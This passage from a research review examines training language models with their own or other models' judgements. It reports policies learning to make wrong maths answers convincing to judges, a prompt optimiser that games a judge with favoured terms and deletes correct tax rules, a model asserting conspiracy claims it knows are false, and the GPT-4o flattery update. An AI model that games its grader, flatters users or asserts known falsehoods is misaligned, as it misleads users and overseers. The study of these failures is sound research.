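Zhou also checked whether training had changed the answers or only the judge. On a smaller set of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the starting judge accepted 65% of the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, but they became more convincing to that judge. The newly convincing errors were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

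In a control run, Zhou used the same data and algorithm but chose the preferred answers by comparing them with the true solutions. Acceptance then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. The judge's verdicts, not DPO, had therefore caused the inflation.

### Other judges and panels

The obvious remedy is to use other models as judges. Zhou had several models score the same answers without further training, and also formed a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model and the panel accepted.

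| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% |

These figures again come from the mildest run. Averaged over all three, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

Zhou argues that the judges share a blind spot because each assesses how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible to all of them, no voting rule can help, whether it requires a majority or unanimity.

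The figures partly support this. If the three judges had made independent mistakes, all three would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. All three actually accepted 55%, so overlapping mistakes account for about 8 percentage points. Each judge alone accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is a larger problem than the overlap.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward didn't solve this. In those runs, the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Using Llama as the only judge worked better. The final gap was 0.40, about a third smaller than the 0.61 gap when the policy judged itself on the same small set of problems.

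### Answering before judging

Making the judge write down its own answer first worked much better. Zhou initially told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer throughout.

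If the judge works out its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The judge solved about 93% of these problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9%, which means that seeing the answer influenced its verdict, an effect Zhou calls anchoring. In the Boardwalk example, a judge that sees "The Stone Roses" may find it plausible, while one that has to name the band first may write "Oasis" and then reject "The Stone Roses".

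Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. When Zhou used this version as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The method stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

The remedy also had an unusual advantage in this experiment because the policy had to answer without reasoning first. The judge was the same model, but it solved 93% of the problems while the policy solved about 20%. When a policy can reason as well as its judge, the judge's answer is in effect one more sample from the same model. The method then resembles majority voting in rewarding agreement between samples, so it will not catch a misconception that the model repeats consistently.

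Having a judge attempt a task before grading answers doesn't help if the judge can't solve the task. In a programming test, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured the gap between how often they accepted their pick and how often it passed hidden tests. Attempting the problem first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion.

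Solving also takes more text than scoring. When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with a Gemma policy, the solving judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the scoring judge only 256, so some of the benefit in that experiment may have come from the higher limit. The method needs a final answer that a program can match. It could check a name or a date in a biography, but no single reply is correct when the question is how well an answer suits a music journalist.

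### Where acceptance did not run away

The gap of 0.74 comes from a setting in which Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and required answers in a fixed format so that errors would be common. Developers who want accurate answers would normally let the model reason. The table compares the judge's false-positive rate after training in this setting and others.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | False-positive rate | Measured gap | Largest possible gap |
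|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school maths, no reasoning | 21% | 91% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 8B, school maths, no reasoning | 32% | 93% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 4B, varied school maths, with reasoning | 84% | 54% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | Not reported | −0.04 | 0.11 |

The largest possible gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct is 1 minus accuracy. This limit is mostly a matter of arithmetic, since a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou presents it as a testable prediction. In the experiments, self-judged training brought the gap close to the limit when accuracy was low, but the gap stayed well below the limit when accuracy was high.

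TruthfulQA, the only factual test here, showed no inflation, as the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right. This is encouraging for models that are already accurate, but it doesn't show that self-judgement is reliable for factual work in general, because 89% of the answers were right, which left little room for inflation. In the biographies in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, more than half of the claims were unsupported even after training, so by the formula a lenient judge could produce a large gap there. Zhou's training experiments don't settle whether it would, because they used short answers and mostly school maths.

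After training, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers when it was allowed to reason. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers for it to accept.

Results also varied between models and between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, the gap widened from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63 in three of five runs, and the other two showed no inflation. Llama-3.1-8B was a stricter judge, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its gap grew less. In the main experiment, accuracy stayed flat over five rounds, so the harm was a misleading score and wasted training.

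### How judge skill affects exploitation

Exploitation can occur even when accuracy isn't lowered by suppressed reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, let the policies write worked solutions to the same kind of school maths problem and found a similar pattern. The judges were separate, frozen models, so the policies did not grade themselves. Each judge answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution was right, without reasoning first, and GRPO used the strength of its "Yes" as the reward.

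The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that started at 33% accuracy. The AUROC figures describe each judge before training. Wang set each threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | AUROC | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
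| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Even the best judge accepted nearly half of the wrong answers by the end of training. It scored one solution 0.82 that correctly worked out three children's totals as 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

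Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were more skilled, as measured by AUROC, were eventually fooled less (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The relationship could be very strong or quite weak, and the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests because many pairings share a judge or a policy. Judge size alone was a poor guide, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave very different results.

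The evidence is inconclusive on whether more skilled judges take longer to be fooled. The correlation between a judge's skill and the time it took to be fooled was 0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. Another explanation is that the time depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Two comparisons planned in advance went against this explanation, and in one of them the judge with the larger capability advantage over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But across all 12 pairings, Wang could not distinguish between the two explanations.

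No pairing of policy and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. When Wang used the true answers as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges don't fully explain its failure to improve. The weakest judges do seem to have caused its accuracy to collapse to 2% or 9%, since nothing similar happened with true answers. The runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made the collapse worse.

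### Self-judgement beside an outside reward

*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that self-judgement helped as a small addition to a reward from another source. The model carries out multi-step tasks, such as household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) or finding a product in a simulated online shop (WebShop). It first writes a strategy and then acts on it, and the simulation rewards success. The model then reviews its actions and lists those that neither followed the strategy nor advanced the task. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each listed action. The review itself is not rewarded, so the model has no direct incentive to write a flattering one.

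Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of these reviews, measured as agreement with GPT-5.5's reviews of the same actions, rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 found fault with about 62% of actions at first and 31% later. Part of the rise therefore comes from the policy taking fewer faulty actions, since a judge that never found fault would have improved from 38% to 69%. The reviews also improved, missing 11% of faulty actions, down from 26%, and wrongly listing about 10% of sound ones, down from about 30%.

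A separate audit of 400 attempts, done with GPT-5.5, confirmed no cases in which the policy only appeared to follow its strategy. It flagged 1.5% of attempts in one simulation and 3% in the other as suspected cases.

Adding self-judgement to the otherwise complete method helped a 3-billion-parameter model more in the online shop, where success rose from 64.6% to 73.4%, than in the household simulation, where it rose from 87.9% to 88.6%. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered success in the shop to 61.8%, below the 64.6% without self-judgement. Xue and colleagues conclude that a heavy penalty makes training rely too much on the model's verdicts.

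However, a penalty with a small weight can still have a large influence. If every attempt under one strategy fails, all the outcome rewards are 0 and only the penalties differ between actions. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives a penalty of 0.01 as much influence as one of 0.1. This may be why a penalty of 0.01 produced 73.3% success in the shop, almost the same as 0.1. The outcome reward limits the influence of self-judgement mainly when some attempts succeed and others fail.

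### Self-critique in reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the pessimistic results more directly in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. In their method, Critique-GRPO, the policy writes seven answers to a maths problem. If all seven are wrong, the policy revises them in response to critiques, and one revision joins the seven answers in the GRPO update. The table shows average scores on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge after training Qwen3-8B on 4,000 problems.

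| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.2% |
| GRPO with known answers | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, with known answers | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, with only a notice that the answer is wrong | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, self-critique without a reference answer | 66.1% |
| Critique-GRPO, self-critique with the known answer | 68.1% |
| Critique-GRPO, critique by GPT-4o | 68.3% |

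When the prompt included the known answer, the model's own critiques were about as useful as GPT-4o's. Without it, they were about as useful as telling the model only that its answer was wrong, but training on them still beat ordinary GRPO by 2.3 points. Critique-GRPO builds on Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, so the fairer comparison is with Dr. GRPO, which it beat by 1.6 points. Some of the tests are also very small. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, a single problem is worth 3.3 points, and training on self-critiques made without the known answer scored no higher than Dr. GRPO.

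It is unclear how independent this version was. Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of external supervision, with the model evaluating its answers without any reference. But in their general account of the training, a program sets the rewards by checking against known answers, and the critic tries again whenever its verdict disagrees with that check. If either step applied here, the critiques relied on known answers. They also report each training method's best performance during the run, so the table would not show a later decline.

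### Differences that could explain the clash

The best-supported explanation is that even a few outside checks can keep self-judgement from going wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but in a much longer run it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the judge the true answers for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Xue and colleagues' success doesn't contradict Zhou, because their simulation reported whether every attempt had succeeded.

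Differences in the length of training could also explain some of the disagreement. Stopping when accuracy on a set of test problems peaked would have avoided the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, but the judge would still have been exploitable, and this method requires known answers to the test problems. Reporting the best result of a run, as in the Critique-GRPO experiments, leaves out whatever happens later in training.

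The policy's starting accuracy also matters. Before Critique-GRPO training, Qwen3-8B solved 82% of the problems in one standard maths test, so a lenient judge had fewer errors to reward than in Zhou's main experiment. But high starting accuracy doesn't explain everything, because Wang's larger policy started at 61% and still gained little or nothing from any judge.

The judges' assessments also varied in detail, from a one-word verdict in Wang's study to a short scored assessment in Zhou's and a step-by-step critique of each solution in Critique-GRPO. Such a critique may involve working out an answer independently, which made the judge reliable in Zhou's experiment. But telling Zhou's judge to do this was not enough, so a long critique does not guarantee a reliable judgement.

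None of these studies varies all of these features on one model. A useful test would be to train a model using Critique-GRPO with self-critique and no known answers, and to continue well past the point where it performs best. During training, a hidden check would measure how many wrong answers the critic accepts.

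## What developers report about self-critique in their models

Companies that train large commercial models are well placed to compare a model trained with self-critique to the same model trained without it, but they rarely publish such comparisons. Their accounts are useful because most of the experiments used small models and a single kind of task, while the companies train far larger models on many tasks at once and release them to the public. But each company chooses what to disclose, and a released model's scores reflect its size and training data as well as its rewards. The accounts are therefore good evidence that a company used a method and had the problems it admits to, but weak evidence of how much the method helped.

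### Constitutional AI

The first large use of self-critique in training was Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The "constitution" is a set of written principles for judging answers. Anthropic describes two training phases. In the first, the model criticises and revises its own responses using the principles and a few worked examples, and is then trained on the revisions. In the second, a model uses the principles to choose the more harmless of two responses, and these choices replace human choices in reinforcement learning.

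Anthropic reported that the resulting model was both more helpful and more harmless than a model trained on human feedback, although people had labelled data only for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also compared revisions made with and without a critique. Writing a critique first improved the revisions of smaller models but made little difference for the largest ones, which fits the doubts about critiques that Saunders and colleagues had raised earlier that year. The method was aimed at harmful content, so these results don't show whether self-critique makes answers more accurate.

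In 2024, Anthropic described a variant for training Claude's character, in which Claude wrote several responses to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted a list of traits. A preference model then learned from the rankings. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current constitution, describes at length the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so earlier models helped to write the standard that later ones apply.

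Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to produce many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic doesn't specify which version of Claude does the ranking, which models' responses it ranks, or how much the rankings count compared with other rewards. Anthropic also pays crowd workers to choose between responses, so human judgement still plays some part.

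### How Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gives much more detail in *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Kimi K2 is an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. In reinforcement learning, programs check its answers to most maths and programming tasks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judges its own answers:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
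2. As the policy, K2 writes several responses to a prompt.
3. As the critic, K2 compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. The ranking supplies the reward for updating the policy.
5. Throughout training, the policy's answers to checkable tasks serve to update the critic.

Under the core rubrics, answers should be clear and relevant, sound natural in conversation, and keep an objective tone without flattery. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid responses from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they are good. The second rule would forbid the self-praising notes in Zhu, Tao and colleagues' experiment. Moonshot's staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of prompt. The critic can weigh the rubrics against its own prior judgement, so they don't fully determine its verdict.

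None of the published rubrics includes a check for factual accuracy, although Moonshot lists factuality among the aims of the method. The false answer "The Stone Roses played their first concert there" breaks no rule, whereas the correct answer "Great question! Oasis played their first concert there" breaks the rule on praise. The critic could still reject the false answer from its own knowledge, or if a staff-written rubric covers accuracy.

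For each response, training minimises

$$\left(r - \bar{r} - \tau \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the response's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that prompt, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{now}}$ are the response's probabilities under the previous and current policy, and $\tau$ limits the size of the change. The expression is zero when the response's probability has grown by a factor of $e^{(r-\bar{r})/\tau}$. Suppose two responses earn 1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The update then aims to multiply the winner's probability by 2.72 and the loser's by 0.37, which shifts the odds between them by a factor of 7.39.

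That is the same factor as in the majority-vote example with $\beta$ at 0.5. Each update also starts from the previous policy, as in He and colleagues' theorem, so any consistent preference of the critic can compound. As restraints, Moonshot has the model imitate hand-picked examples for part of the training and penalises responses that exceed a length limit.

### Keeping the critic up to date

Moonshot keeps training the critic on the policy's latest answers to tasks with known results, so that the critic keeps up as the policy changes. If the policy starts to write neat maths solutions with wrong totals, checking them against the answer key reveals the errors, and the critic can learn to score such solutions lower. Moonshot expects this training to improve the critic's judgement of essays and advice too.

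That expectation is the least certain part of the design. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a few true answers prevented a collapse, but they were for problems of the same kind as the rest. K2's method depends on the benefit carrying over from maths and programming to essays. In Kadavath and colleagues' study, self-predictions carried over poorly from trivia to a different task. Moonshot has not published the critic's accuracy on open-ended answers, with or without the updates.

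For some factual claims, Moonshot uses a separately trained judge to flag sentences that state a fact without supporting evidence in the context, such as a document or search result, and uses its verdicts as a reward. If K2 summarises an article about a concert, such a judge can flag a date that doesn't appear in the article, but it can't detect that the article has the date wrong.

K2's scores fit this focus. It scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model keeps to supplied documents, ahead of every other open model in the comparison. On SimpleQA, which tests recall without documents, it answered 31.0% of questions correctly, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4.1. The contrast between the two results may have little to do with the rewards, because recall depends heavily on a model's size and pretraining.

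In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes from users. So a model trained with self-critique can be popular, but the votes don't measure how much the self-critique contributed.

### A lean towards confident answers

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even on uncertain matters, because the rules penalise disclaimers and hedging, such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics reward a single direct answer. The two published rules don't mention hedging, so either the list is incomplete or the critic applies the ban on self-assessment broadly.

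Unlike Damani and colleagues' reward, the critic's written criteria can favour overstatement, which matters for factual accuracy. Suppose K2 assigns only 60% probability to its answer to the Boardwalk question. "Probably Oasis, but I'm not certain" would be the more honest reply, but the critic may rank it below a plain "Oasis" and also below a plain "The Stone Roses". Even a critic that applied the criteria perfectly would have this bias.

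Moonshot extended the method in its next major version, Kimi K2.5. According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), models that write out their evaluations now judge programming, search and document-making agents as well as conversation. Their judgements supplement rewards based on checked results, and cover qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different tasks so that the policy can't raise its reward by exploiting a single one. The report names Kimi K2 as the judge for some visual puzzles but doesn't identify the judge for general tasks. If K2 judges those too, an older model is evaluating a newer one, so the method is no longer strictly self-evaluation.

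### Claude grading work labelled as Claude's

Anthropic often has Claude models grade transcripts of other Claude models in safety tests, so it measures whether they are lenient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a weaker model carries out simulated tasks and sometimes does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The grader scores each transcript for safety on a ten-point scale. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another leading model, and the difference between the scores measures the bias.

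Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when the system prompt identified it as Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, reports a clear bias of about 0.1 points, the first since Claude Opus 4.7.

That is about 1% of the scale. Chae and colleagues' labels shifted ratings of story ingredients by about 7% of their scale, perhaps because judgements of taste are more open to bias than checks against a list of forbidden actions. In both tests, Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own or another Claude's.

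Anthropic's test deliberately uses text that the grader didn't write, so it can't detect a preference for familiar wording or shared reasoning. In another part of the April card, Claude Opus 4.6 graded how well models followed the constitution, and Anthropic acknowledges there that a model may score well just because it reasons like its grader. Rubrics may not remove the problem, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that self-preference is especially harmful when models help to improve themselves.

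### Training for factual accuracy

Anthropic calls reducing hallucinations a core training objective, but the cards don't state whether Claude's own verdicts contribute to it. On a set of difficult questions answered without search, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This was slightly below the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score doesn't show such a change, since a model would score 0.57 with either 70% right and 13% wrong or 75% right and 18% wrong.

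Models can state claims that they recognise as false. When system prompts asked Mythos 5.1 to assert conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, it complied more often than other recent Claude models. It identified the claims as false in its written reasoning, but asserted them anyway because it judged the harm to be low. A judge that only checked whether the model recognised the claims as false would miss this failure.

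### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The added reward favoured pleasing users, though it relied on their feedback rather than the model's judgement of its own answers.

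Standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked favourable. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company also noted that stored memories of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did.

The case is relevant to personalisation because real users gave the ratings. Their approval is better evidence of what they like than a model's guess, but optimising for it made the answers worse. A model that accurately predicted each user's thumbs-up would pass on the same bias. OpenAI didn't publish the weight of the new reward or a version of the update without it, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed to the problem.

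### A tuned judge in commercial use

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems that review contracts and software. In these systems, one model rewrites another's prompt to raise its score, without changing any weights. The models all come from one family, so this is close to self-judgement but not the same.

One judge rated the quality of software folders from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 folders that senior engineers had rated, it matched their ratings exactly 80% of the time (12 of 15). On the full set of 54 folders, it matched the reference ratings 51.9% of the time (28 of 54). If it still matched the same 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A second model, adjusted to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, had supplied the ratings for those 39, and its errors may explain part of the drop.

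Four rounds of rewriting the criteria brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement on the full set from 42.6% to 51.9%. The original prompt had reached 46.3%, so the overall gain was agreement on three more folders, which could be chance.

The optimiser also found ways to satisfy judges without improving the work. When one judge favoured certain terms in written explanations, the optimiser made the contract reviewer start every explanation with them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer did not find defects any more accurately. The optimiser also fitted the prompt to an incorrect outside label. A software error had marked a contract without the required tax clauses as acceptable, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt.

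### What the companies leave out

| Models | Use of self-judgement disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude ranks possible responses using the constitution | Which version does the ranking, how much it counts, and whether it affects factual training |
| Kimi K2 | K2 ranks its own responses in pairs | Whether policy and critic share weights, how rankings become numbers, and how often the critic is wrong |
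| Kimi K2.5 | Model judges with several rubrics, extending K2's method | Which model judges general tasks, and results without these judges |

None of these accounts describes a reward for tailoring answers to an individual user's profile. Under Moonshot's core rubrics, answers should be brief unless the task requires more, which would suit someone filling in a quiz sheet better than a music journalist, who may want more detail.

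Some of the missing figures would be easy to produce. Moonshot already has answer keys for the tasks that update its critic, so it could report the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts at the start and end of training. In Zhou's audit, the problem showed up in that figure while accuracy stayed flat.
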